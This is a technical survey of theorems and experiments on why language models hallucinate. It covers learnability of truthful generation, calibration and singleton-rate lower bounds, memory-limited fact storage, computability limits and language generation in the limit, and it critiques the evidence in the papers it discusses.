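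The experiments with real models are weak evidence too. In one, the researchers trained two Qwen language models on 600 answers to open-ended questions and compared their output with common wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. The resemblance rose from 0.198 to about 0.25 in the smaller model and from 0.187 to about 0.21 in the larger one. But they measured resemblance by the overlap between strings of characters, which can rise when a model only changes its style.

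In another experiment, they counted a generated picture as a hallucination if its features fell outside regions typical of real cats and dogs. The hallucination rate fluctuated during training while the loss fell. But they had set each region's boundary to exclude 10% of real test images, so even a perfect generator could have a rate of several per cent.

### Learning to stay within the facts

A generator is truthful if all its outputs are in the set T of facts, even if it doesn't copy its source. Wu and colleagues ask what a learner must know about T to meet this standard, given a finite sample from a source that never errs.

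Wu and colleagues start with a proper learner, which has to choose its model from a fixed class, such as all the settings of one network's weights. An agnostic guarantee would ensure, without any assumptions about the source or the facts, that the learner's error rate is close to some multiple of the lowest error rate in the class. They prove that no proper learner can have this guarantee, even when the class contains only two models.

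In their construction, statements are numbers between 0 and 1. One model draws evenly from the lower half and the other from the upper half. There are two possible worlds:

- In the first, every number in the lower half is true, but only a very long finite list of numbers in the upper half is.
- In the second, every number in the upper half is true, but only a long finite list in the lower half is.

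In both worlds, the source draws half its examples from each half of the range and states only truths. One of the models never errs, and the other almost surely errs every time, because a random number has zero probability of being on a finite list. The learner can tell the worlds apart only if an example from a list repeats. If each list is much longer than the square of the sample size, a repeat is unlikely. So for any learner and any sample size, there is a case in which the learner has more than a 1/3 chance of picking the model that always errs.

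Learning to approximate a distribution is easier in this sense. For any finite class, a proper learner can find a model whose total variation distance from the source is at most about three times the smallest in the class. But in the example, the better model is 1/2 away from the source, so the bound is about 1.5. Total variation never exceeds 1, so either model meets the bound.

An improper learner may output any distribution, including one that only repeats the training set. To rule out this trivial solution, Wu and colleagues also require the model to be at least as informative as the source. We can measure informativeness by entropy, for example, or by the probability a distribution assigns to statements outside the training set. They prove that a learner can satisfy both requirements if T belongs to a known class of sets with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of statements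 that sets in the class can divide into true and false in every possible way.

For example, suppose each statement gives a time at which a museum is open, and the museum opens and closes once a day. The true times then form an interval. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, because any interval that contains 9:00 and 15:00 also contains noon. If the source mentions 10:10, 13:45 and 16:30, the learner can also state any time between 10:10 and 16:30 without risk. After 199 examples, the expected probability that the source's next example falls outside the range seen so far is at most 2/200, or 1%.

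The general rule has two steps:

1. Keep every set in the class that contains all the examples.
2. Among all distributions that would err less than ε of the time under each remaining set, choose the most informative.

The true set always remains, so the error rate is below ε. With enough examples, the source itself probably meets the condition in step 2, so the chosen distribution is at least as informative as the source. For a class of VC dimension d, the number of examples needed is at most of the order of

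[d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)] / ε,

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is computationally inefficient.

They also construct classes that need at least on the order of d/ε examples. In these, half of 2d statements are true, and the learner has to make unseen statements as often as the source does. They claim in the proof that at least three quarters of the unseen statements are false, but the correct minimum is one half. This error affects only the constant. A class is much easier if every possible T contains the same large core of statements, because the learner can then draw from that core after a single example.

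Finite VC dimension isn't enough for a proper learner. Suppose T is one of two sets of 100 statements that share a single statement, and the source only ever makes that one. An improper learner can repeat it. But if a proper learner has only two models available, each drawing evenly from a different set, it has to guess, and a wrong guess gives an error rate of 99%. Real language models are closer to the proper learner, because developers fix the architecture before training. Wu and colleagues give a test that uses only the training data. If some available model errs at most ε of the time under every set that remains after step 1, choosing it is safe, as long as the true set belongs to the class.

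*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for questions with many correct answers. It assumes only that the rule for deciding which answers are correct comes from a small class. When the demonstrated answers are all correct, this is weaker than assuming that the source itself comes from a small class. Under this weaker assumption, maximising likelihood, the usual way to train a language model, can fail.

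Suppose each question asks for a factor of a different number, and the class contains two rules, one that accepts only factors and one that accepts anything. A model that memorises the training answers and answers every other question with a random number reaches the highest possible likelihood, because the second rule permits all its answers. A learner that gives only answers that both rules accept is always correct. Joshi and colleagues give a general method that doesn't try to match the source's distribution. Its error falls in proportion to log|R|/m, where |R| is the number of possible rules and m is the number of demonstrations.

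### Do real facts come from a small class?

Wu and colleagues note that their assumption holds if a neural network can decide which statements are true, since networks have a finite VC dimension. They compare this network to the reward model that developers train on human ratings to improve a chatbot's answers. But a finite VC dimension can still be enormous. A network with a billion 32-bit weights can represent up to 2 to the power of 32 billion rules, so log|R| is at most about 22 billion nats. For an error rate of 1%, Joshi and colleagues' formula then suggests about 2 trillion demonstrations, ignoring constants.

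The size of the class also has to reflect real structure in the facts. For birthdays, T contains one date for each person, and any combination of dates is possible, so the VC dimension is the number of people. If someone is missing from the training data, all 365 dates remain possible after step 1, and the learner can almost never risk stating that person's birthday. The theorem still applies, but the model mostly repeats birthdays it has seen. With arithmetic and opening hours, it can state more facts it hasn't seen, because a few examples rule out many possibilities.

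*Innovation* (2026) reaches a stricter conclusion for facts without such structure. It assumes that true statements are rare among possible statements and that no unseen statement is more likely to be true than another. With high probability, a model then hallucinates at a rate proportional to how often it goes beyond its training data, and it can avoid hallucination entirely only by staying within that data.

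## Rare facts, limited memory and the least possible hallucination

A model can avoid errors by repeating its training data, but ordinary training doesn't produce such a model. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, rewards it for matching the whole distribution the text came from, including the part missing from the training data. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a minimum error rate for pretrained models in their 2026 *Nature* paper.

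### Generating is harder than checking

The proof compares generating valid responses with checking them. Suppose that the source p never errs. In the "is it valid?" test, a fair coin decides whether a classifier receives a response from the source or an error picked at random from E, and the classifier has to tell which. Any language model p̂ can serve as this classifier. It accepts a response if its own probability for that response is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of test cases it gets wrong, then

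err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term compares the probabilities that the model and the source give to T, the set of accepted responses:

δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately:

1. Each accepted error turns up in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. The model's total probability for these errors is therefore at least twice their contribution to err_iiv.
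2. Rejected valid responses contribute half of 1 − p(T) to err_iiv, so doubling gives 1 − p(T). The model gives rejected responses a total probability of at least 1 − p(T) − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this can fall on valid responses, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors.

Adding the two parts gives the bound. Kalai and colleagues also prove a version for models that respond to prompts, in which the middle term is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt. For birthdays in a fixed format, this term is 2/364, or 0.55%.

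Suppose the source always gives the right birthday, and 20% of questions concern people who are missing from the training data. The table compares three models that know everyone else's birthday:

| Response about missing people | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random date | 10% | 0 | 19.45% | 19.95% |
| "I don't know" | 10% | 20% | None | 0 |
| "I don't know", and the same for everyone else | 50% | 100% | None | 0 |

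The first model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects the right dates for the missing people. The other two models never err. They abstain where the source would give a date, and the resulting δ makes zero error consistent with the bound.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose we multiply the model's probabilities for all responses in T by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the log loss with respect to s is p̂(T) − p(T), whose absolute value is δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so a model flexible enough to make this change has not yet reached a minimum of the loss. A small δ is only a weak form of calibration, because even a model that gives every response the same probability has δ = 0.

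The bound is no longer useful once later training has raised δ, and Kalai and colleagues accept that a model that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. They therefore regard hallucination as an unintended result of how developers train and evaluate models, with scores that reward guessing, not as an inherent deficiency of language models. The second model in the table supports this view, at least for a system with enough memory to store whose birthdays were in its training data.

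A poor representation can also make err_iiv large. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. Take the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", with the possible endings "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it can't favour the right ending for both. If the two prompts are equally common and each has one valid ending, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least 1/2. When each prompt has a single valid response, the proof doesn't need the calibration term δ, so the result holds whether or not the model is calibrated. Here, proving that the representation is inadequate also proves that the model will hallucinate, because it can't abstain.

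### Facts seen only once

To apply the bound to rare facts, we need to know the missing mass, which is the probability that the next example from the source did not occur in the training sample. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it from the sample alone, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The estimate is the share of examples in the sample that occur exactly once. If a sample of ten birthday notices has five for Einstein, three for Curie and one each for two other people, the estimated missing mass is 2/10.

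This works because, if we remove one example at random from a sample of N, the remaining N − 1 examples lack that item exactly when it occurred only once in the full sample. The expected share of single occurrences therefore equals the expected missing mass of a sample of N − 1 examples, which is within 1/N of the value for N. Kalai and colleagues use a result of David McAllester and Luis Ortiz to show that the estimate is also reliable for a single sample. With a million examples, it is within about 0.6 percentage points of the missing mass at least 99% of the time.

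In their model of arbitrary facts, each prompt has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of all others. The source gives this answer or abstains. Let sr, the singleton rate, be the number of prompts that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N. For any training method, with probability at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to prompt c. The main step of the proof uses the fact that the training data contain nothing about the answers to unseen prompts. We can therefore imagine that somebody picks those answers after training has finished, so the classifier does no better than a coin flip on them.

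The third term is large unless there are many training examples. With a singleton rate of 20%, δ = 0 and birthdays as the facts, the bound gives a minimum error rate of about 19% for a billion examples and 7.7% for a million. For 10,000 examples the bound is negative, so it doesn't rule out an error rate of zero.

For large N, the bound is nearly the best possible. A calibrated learner can memorise every answer in its training data. For the remaining prompts, it can abstain as often as the source does and otherwise pick an answer at random. Its error rate is then at most about sr. This learner makes no mistakes on facts that appear once in the training data, so the theorem does not imply that a model must get such facts wrong. The singleton rate matters because it estimates how often users will ask about facts that are missing from the training data.

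The result goes back to Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), which did not cover prompts or abstentions. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments have largely confirmed the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

### Going beyond the training data

*Innovation* shows that a model can't avoid these bounds by giving up calibration if it still makes new statements. The paper defines the innovation rate as the probability that an output is absent from the training data. Let m be the largest possible number of true statements and u the number of unseen ones.

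Because the paper treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, given the training data, each is true with probability at most m/u. However the model divides its probability among new statements, the expected share that falls on true ones is also at most m/u. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average, then gives, with probability at least 1 − η,

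hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − m/(ηu)).

The probability here is over all the worlds that fit the training data. The bound holds even if the model is not calibrated. It also has no term that grows with the size of the training set, whereas Kalai and Vempala had to assume more about the world to remove such a term.

Birthdays don't fully meet the premise that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Once a model has read somebody's birthday, the other 364 dates are false for that person, while each date for an unknown person has a 1/365 chance of being right. But the proof only needs a limit on how likely any unseen statement is to be true. With 1/365 as the limit and η = 5%, there is a 95% probability that at least 94.5% of the probability a model gives to unseen statements is on false ones. If the model states unseen birthdays in 10% of its outputs, its hallucination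 rate is then at least 9.45%, with the same 95% probability.

The premise fails badly for facts that follow a rule, such as sums. The paper allows some unseen statements to be up to r times as likely to be true as the average, but its bound weakens as r grows and soon becomes trivial.

A weaker bound holds with higher probability. A model that spreads its probability over many new statements puts most of it on false ones, because few are true. If it concentrates on one new statement, that statement is almost certainly false. The hallucination rate is therefore at least the innovation rate divided by m + 1, with probability at least 1 − m/u. For a million facts, this minimum is only about a millionth of the innovation rate, so the claim that the two rates are comparable depends on the earlier bound.

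In the paper's main experiment, the researchers trained very simple models on 2,350 customer reviews to predict each word from the previous one to six words. A person and four language models then judged whether each output could be a review. The share of outputs judged not to be reviews closely followed the innovation rate. This is weak evidence about large language models, because they write new sentences that make sense far more often than these simple models do.

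### What it costs to remember a fact

All these bounds allow the model to remember everything in its training data. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a model that can't. They assume that the facts are n claims chosen at random from the plausible ones, that all other plausible claims are false, and that every fact appears in training. After training, the model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a fact.

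Computer scientists have long studied the version with yes/no scores. A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom introduced in 1970, is a compact record of a set that always accepts members but sometimes accepts other items. To see how much memory such a record needs, suppose we have a numbered list of random rules, each of which accepts any given claim with probability 1%. We go through the list until we find a rule that accepts all n facts. This takes about 100ⁿ attempts, so storing the rule's number takes n·log₂ 100 bits, or 6.64 bits per fact. That rule still accepts about 1% of false claims.

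Guo and Li prove that no method does better when true facts are a tiny share of plausible claims, and they extend the result to scores of any kind. If μ_K is the distribution of scores on facts and μ_N the distribution on false claims, the memory needed is

n·D(μ_K‖μ_N) bits,

apart from terms that are small compared with n. D is the KL divergence with logarithms to base 2. In the example, it measures how unlikely it is that a rule chosen without regard to the facts would treat them as well as required.

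Forgetting some facts makes the record cheaper. If the model forgets a share f of facts and accepts a share a of false claims, the cost per fact is

(1 − f) log₂[(1 − f)/a] + f log₂[f/(1 − a)].

| False claims accepted | Bits per fact, none forgotten | 10% forgotten | 50% forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.32 | 2.54 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 5.51 | 2.33 |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 8.50 | 3.98 |
| One in a million | 19.93 | 17.47 | 8.97 |

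When the model retains every fact, each halving of the false-acceptance rate requires one more bit per fact. Even a low rate can matter, because false claims far outnumber true ones. At a rate of 1%, the model accepts between three and four wrong birthdays for each right one.

Guo and Li conclude that a model with limited memory can't eliminate false acceptances unless it rejects everything. Their conclusion depends on there being an unlimited number of false claims for every fact. If the facts are birthdays, there are only 365 possible claims per fact, and a model can store a complete list of the true ones in 9.95 bits per fact and make no errors. If the model also knows that everyone has exactly one birthday, the list takes 8.51 bits per fact. By contrast, a list of 15,000 random 15-letter strings would take about 58 bits per string.

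### Why confident errors can be optimal

Guo and Li prove that under log loss, a model with too little memory is most efficient when it gives some false claims the same score as facts, rather than becoming unsure about everything. For given limits on the average loss for facts and for false claims, the only optimal pattern gives every fact the same score x, gives a share q of false claims x as well, and gives the remaining false claims 0. This takes log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact, so with 2 bits per fact, a quarter of all false claims get the same score as facts.

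Part of the reason is that if the model gave a score of 0.3 only to false claims, it could lower that score to 0 and reduce its loss without using more memory. A score above 0 is therefore useful only for false claims that the model can't distinguish from facts, and the model must give those claims the same scores as the facts. Guo and Li use the calculus of variations to show that a single shared score is best.

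A cautious threshold can't remove these errors. Any threshold low enough to accept the facts also accepts the false claims that share their score.

The value of x depends on how much weight training gives to facts and to false claims, so the theorem alone does not make x high. With 2 bits per fact and equal weights for the average loss on each group, x is 0.8. If training instead weights false claims by their true numbers, 364 for every fact, x is about 0.011. This matches the share of facts among the claims with that score, since each fact shares its score with 91 false claims. The model still can't tell them apart, but it is no longer confident about any of them. Its errors are therefore confident only when training shows it too few of the false claims it could encounter.

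Guo and Li tested the prediction by training small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters. As predicted, some false strings received the same high scores as true ones. The models used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their losses and stored roughly 2 bits per parameter. Giving facts more weight in training improved recall but made the models accept many more false strings. When facts had little weight, the scores of both true and false strings spread out instead of gathering at the predicted values.

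In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 facts, either random 13-digit numbers or ISBNs of real books. They used LoRA, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights. A setting called the rank determines how many weights are added. Across 12 runs, the models needed 14–22% more information than the minimum. The results for ISBNs fell in the same range as those for random numbers, so the model's prior knowledge seems not to have helped. The added weights stored only 0.17 bits each at rank 4 and 0.27 bits at rank 2.

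These experiments tested how well models recognise facts, whereas a chatbot also has to produce them. The close agreement with the minimum is good evidence that the theory holds for lists of random strings, but it doesn't show how much memory a large model uses for birthdays.

### When the model has to answer

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, study questions that the model has to answer. There are N questions, each with A equally likely answers. The model sees the answers to M of them and compresses these into B bits. Its error rate over all questions is at least

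(M/N)·e(B/M) + (1 − M/N)(1 − 1/A).

The second term is the cost of guessing on questions it never saw. In the first term, e(r) is the lowest possible error rate on seen questions when the memory has r bits for each, and it follows from a classical formula for lossy compression:

r = log₂ A − h(e) − e·log₂(A − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. Perfect recall needs log₂ A bits per fact. For birthdays, that is 8.51 bits, and accepting errors on 10% of them lowers the cost to 7.19 bits.

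With ten possible answers, 160 bits can store 48 facts perfectly. Wang and colleagues calculate what happens when more facts share those 160 bits, with 5,000 questions in total:

| Facts sharing the memory | Bits per fact | Errors on those facts | Errors on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 83.1% | 83.1% |

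If only correct answers count, the best use of a small memory is to spread it across all the facts, which makes each fact less reliable but gives more correct answers overall. For example, one could write 2¹⁶⁰ random answer sheets and store only the number of the best one, which takes 160 bits. That sheet would have about 845 correct answers out of 5,000, while a model that memorised 48 answers and guessed the rest would get about 543.

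A model that can abstain can do better by answering the 48 questions it knows and declining the rest, but it then has to remember which 48 those are. Wang and colleagues' main theorem doesn't count this list toward the model's memory, although they also derive a version that does. Storing the list of 48 questions out of 5,000 would take about 387 bits, more than twice the memory for the answers themselves. This is another form of Guo and Li's problem, since knowing when to abstain also takes memory. A model that had seen all 5,000 answers could avoid storing the list by learning only the first 48 in alphabetical order, but ordinary training doesn't choose facts that way.

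To test the theory, Wang and colleagues used LoRA to teach language models random links between invented names and digits. The table gives error rates for Qwen3-8B on facts it was trained on, where guessing would be wrong 90% of the time:

| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

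The pattern fits the theory, but a full memory probably isn't the cause. At rank 4, LoRA adds about 3 million weights to this model, and 8,192 digits amount to only 27,000 bits, or less than 0.01 bits per weight. Guo and Li's models stored almost 20 times as much per weight at the same rank. Training made only ten passes through the data, so the models may not have seen each fact often enough to learn it. Wang and colleagues also caution that the rank is only a rough stand-in for the memory in the theorem.

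The wording of the questions also mattered. With 2,048 facts, another model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, made errors on 5.2% of direct questions but 19.6% of paraphrased ones. The theorem doesn't cover this difference because it assumes that a stored fact is equally available however the question is worded.

### Rules compete with facts for memory

Many facts can be derived from others, so a model needs less memory to store them. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a model that had to learn 8,192 independent answers had an error rate of 44.7%. When 820 basic facts determined all the answers, the error rate was 9.1%. Their theory assumes that the model already knows the rules for deriving one answer from another.

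In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu and colleagues count the cost of learning the rules as well. They divide the information that trained weights W contain about the training set S into three parts:

I(W;S) = I(W;Θ) + I(W;B|Θ) + I(W;K|Z̃).

The first part concerns the rules Θ, and the second concerns the basic facts B that no rule explains. The third records which examples K, out of the set Z̃ of all true facts, happened to be in the training set. Only the third part is wasteful, because it adds no information about the world.

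If a model recognises every basic fact, its false-acceptance rate is at least 2^(−b), where b is the number of bits per basic fact left over after the other two parts. Suppose a model retains a million bits and has to recognise 100,000 basic facts. If all the bits go to these facts, each gets 10 and the minimum rate is 0.1%. If the rules take up 200,000 bits, each fact gets 8 and the minimum rises to 0.4%. The theorem also gives a lower bound on the wasted part, based on the generalisation gap, but this bound is usually small. With a million training examples and as many held out, a gap of 10 percentage points proves only that at least about 7,200 bits are wasted.

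When the model may forget some facts, Xu and colleagues' bound is nearly the same as Guo and Li's. At 90% recall and 5.51 bits per fact, both give a false-acceptance rate of about 1%. Anxin Guo worked on both papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Xu and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial facts, each made of three symbols that stood for an entity, a relation and a second entity. Rules allowed two basic facts to imply a third, just as Bob being Alice's father and Carol being Bob's mother implies that Carol is Alice's grandmother. With model size and the number of training facts fixed, increasing the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 led to more false basic facts among those the model accepted. The effect was smaller in larger models. This is consistent with a competition for memory, but the researchers did not measure the three parts of the information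 separately, and more rules may also make training harder.

### How far the premises hold

All of these bounds require facts that nobody could guess. Birthdays come close, but many real facts are partly predictable, such as a country's capital, which is often its largest city. The bounds also weaken when there are few possible answers. For a yes/no question, a random guess is right half the time, and the middle term of Kalai and colleagues' bound is 2, which makes the bound useless.

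Models also hallucinate where the theory predicts few errors. For example, they invent references to books and articles, although real publications usually appear many times online and so should have a low singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues, who give this example, suggest that the cause may be poor models, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

Retrieval relaxes another premise, the limit on memory, as Guo and Li, Wang and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all point out. A model that can search the web doesn't need to store a rare birthday, but it can't retrieve one that nobody has recorded. *Innovation* suggests treating the training data and the searchable documents as a single set of seen statements. A system that makes claims beyond this larger set still risks hallucination, which may be one reason retrieval hasn't eliminated it.

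Memory isn't fixed either, because developers can build larger models. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with about 34 billion parameters could store the birthdays of all 8 billion people alive, if it didn't also have to store their names. Guo and Li reply that training leaves much less room for such facts, because language and reasoning use the same memory and reduce the training loss more. Their LoRA experiments found 0.17 to 0.27 bits per added weight, so usable memory can be far below 2 bits per parameter. Nobody has measured how many bits a commercial model devotes to rare facts, so we can't yet use these theorems to calculate a minimum hallucination rate for one.

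## What no algorithm can promise

More memory would loosen the bounds in the previous section, and more data would leave fewer facts unseen. Neither would remove the limits that computability theory studies, because these apply to every program, however much time and memory it has. The best-known result of this kind for language models comes from *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that journalists and an online encyclopedia have cited such results as fundamental limits of language models.

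### A truth built to defeat every model on a list

The argument has four premises:

- A model is a program that accepts any string and always halts with an output.
- The truth is a function f that gives exactly one correct output for each input.
- A model hallucinates if, however long it trains, its output differs from f on at least one input.
- A program can list all the models in question, counting each stage of training separately.

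The fourth premise holds for all models whose running time grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Xu and colleagues put every current language model in this group.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor introduced in the 19th century. Number the models and the possible inputs. For input sᵢ, run models 0 to i and define the correct answer as something that none of them outputs. In this example, the outputs are numbers, and the correct answer is one more than the largest output of models 0 to i:

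| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Truth | 5 | 8 | 10 |

Model 2 is right about s₀, but model k errs on sₖ and every later input, so every model on the list errs on infinitely many inputs. Asking a model to check its own answers doesn't change this, because the model and its checks together form another program on the list.

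Since a program can list and run the models, a program can also compute f. That program is a model that never errs on f, so it can't be on the list. If the list contains every model that meets the limit on running time, computing f must take longer than that limit.

No program can list all the models that always halt, so for the general case Xu and colleagues construct a separate truth for each model. Every model errs on some computable truth, but for any computable truth there is a model that is always right about it. The real world has only one set of truths, and the theorem doesn't show that a given model errs on them. Suzuki and colleagues construct a single truth on which every model errs infinitely often, but no program can compute that truth.

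Xu and colleagues also give concrete tasks that fast models fail at. One is to list every n-character string that can be made from two given characters. For n = 100, there are about 10³⁰ strings, so no practical system could print them all. A system could instead reply that the list is too long, and Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers doesn't hallucinate. They also accept that their general theorem doesn't apply when a model gets information about the truth from a source other than training examples, such as a database.

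Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, claim to prove that retrieval can eliminate hallucination on questions where every unaided model fails. They define the truth as whatever the retrieval system returns, so the proof doesn't cover real searches, which can return errors such as a misprinted birthday.

### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

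Suppose users ask s₀ half the time, s₁ a quarter of the time, s₂ an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that errs on every question from s₂₀ onwards, and on no others, makes infinitely many errors, but the chance that a user asks one of those questions is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

Suzuki and colleagues use this observation to reply to the diagonal argument. They prove that one training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as we like, whatever the correct answers and the distribution of prompts are. The method memorises the training examples and returns an empty string for any other prompt. The theorem assumes that the training prompts come from the same distribution as the users' prompts and that every training answer is correct.

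The theorem's guarantee requires about 10³⁴ examples to make the probability of hallucination less than 1%, with 99% confidence. This assumes that prompts use 26 letters and a space, and that 99.6% of them have at most 20 characters. The number of examples grows exponentially with prompt length, and a better learning method wouldn't avoid this. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with too few examples, any method has an average error rate of at least 1/2 for some choice of correct answers and some distribution of prompts. They conclude that proofs about practical amounts of data must assume something about natural language.

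The two results are compatible. Xu and colleagues rule out a guarantee that covers every input and holds whatever the truth is. Suzuki and colleagues provide a guarantee about the hallucination rate across a population of inputs, but it requires more data than anyone could collect. Neither result gives an error rate for an existing model.

Suzuki and colleagues count the empty string as a hallucination unless it happens to be an acceptable answer. If we count it as an abstention instead, their memoriser never hallucinates, even after a single example. It then needs the large amount of data only to answer more often.

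### How much can a model answer without ever being wrong?

In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) studies this question for systems that reply "yes", "no" or "abstain". A system is sound if its definite answers are never wrong, and it covers a set of questions if it gives each one a definite answer. A system that always abstains is trivially sound, so the theorem concerns coverage.

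A classic example uses questions of the form "Does this program halt and print 0?" Let A be the set of programs that halt and print 0, and B the set of programs that halt and print 1. Suppose a system F always responds and is correct about every program in A or B. We can then write a program P that gives F a copy of P's own code and does the following:

- If F answers "yes", P prints 1. P is then in B, so the correct answer was "no".
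- If F answers "no" or abstains, P prints 0. P is then in A, so the correct answer was "yes".

F is therefore wrong about P or abstains on it, and no such system can exist. Logicians call A and B computably inseparable. Imamura points out that this part is classical and claims no new theorem of computability theory. Imamura's contribution is to restate the result as a limit on systems that abstain. A system that always responds and never errs can't cover both sides of an inseparable pair.

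Every question about A and B has an answer that we could find by running the program and waiting, but nobody can say in general how long to wait. A system that must always respond therefore has to abstain on some programs that would have halted. It must abstain on infinitely many of them, because we could fix a finite number of abstentions with a table of the right answers. As with errors, though, these abstentions may have a very small probability.

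Imamura's own example is mathematical proof. In a consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, the provable and refutable statements form an inseparable pair. Therefore, no program that always responds can output "yes" for every provable statement and "no" for every refutable one.

### A good network that no algorithm can find

Training is also a computation, so it has limits of its own. In 2022, Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved that accurate and stable networks can exist even when no training algorithm can compute them. They studied numerical problems such as reconstructing an image from a scanner's measurements. For any whole number K above 2, they constructed a class of problems with these properties:

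- No algorithm, even a randomised one, can compute a network that is correct to K digits with a probability above 1/2.
- An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but there is no limit on how much training data it may need.
- An algorithm can reach K − 2 digits with a fixed amount of data.

The cause is that a computer can read a real number only to a finite number of digits. For example, suppose we want the non-negative numbers x₁ and x₂ with the smallest sum for which x₁ + a·x₂ = 1. If a is slightly below 1, the solution is (1, 0), and if a is slightly above 1, the solution is very close to (0, 1). When a is exactly 1, an algorithm that reads ever more precise approximations of a can never rule out that a is slightly above or below 1. It has to stop at some point, and its answer will be at least about 0.7 away from the solution for some value of a consistent with the approximations it has read.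 Yet for each a, there is a trivial network that always outputs a correct pair.

Either pair would do if we only wanted the sum to be almost as small as possible, so the impossibility depends on what counts as an error. Colbrook and colleagues also describe conditions under which an algorithm can compute stable networks. The difficulty doesn't arise in this form with text, because a computer reads text exactly.

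### Generating from an unknown language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study a learner that chooses its own outputs, whereas in the diagonal argument somebody else chooses the questions. An opponent picks a target language, an infinite set of strings, from a list that the learner also knows. The opponent then reveals the target's strings one at a time, in any order, until every string has eventually appeared. After each string, the learner must output one that the opponent hasn't revealed. It succeeds if, after some finite time, every output belongs to the target. This is the finite-mistakes guarantee from the first section.

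Suppose the list begins with the whole numbers, the even numbers, the multiples of 3, the multiples of 10 and the multiples of 7, and the target is the even numbers. A learner that always uses the first language on the list that fits the examples would use the whole numbers forever, because they include every even number, and it might keep outputting odd numbers.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method, which avoids this. In round n, the learner considers the first n languages. It uses the last one that fits the examples and lies inside every earlier language that also fits them.

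| Round | Revealed | Language used | Possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Whole numbers | 7 (wrong) |
| 2 | 50 | Even numbers | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | Even numbers | 12 |
| 4 | 40 | Multiples of 10 | 30 |
| 5 | 22 | Even numbers | 14 |

In round 4, the learner uses the wrong language, but its output is still valid because every multiple of 10 is even. In the general proof, any language that comes before the target and doesn't contain all of it eventually fails to fit an example. Only finitely many languages come before the target, so after some finite time, all the earlier ones that remain contain the target. From then on, the learner uses either the target or a language inside it, so every output is valid.

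The theorem holds for every countable list, meaning one whose entries can be numbered. Naming the target is much harder. E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that no algorithm can always name it, even for some simple families of languages, as *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) recounts. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) reports that Kleinberg and Mullainathan also have a generation method for finite lists that is correct after a fixed number of different examples, and that this number depends only on the list. For an infinite list, the opponent can delay the informative examples arbitrarily long.

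### Validity against breadth

The drawback of this method is that the learner may keep moving to narrower languages. For example, a list might contain the set of all whole numbers and, for every j, a language Lⱼ that consists of the numbers from 1 to j and all the powers of 10. A learner that outputs only new powers of 10 never errs, but if the target is the set of all whole numbers, it produces at most seven of the first million.

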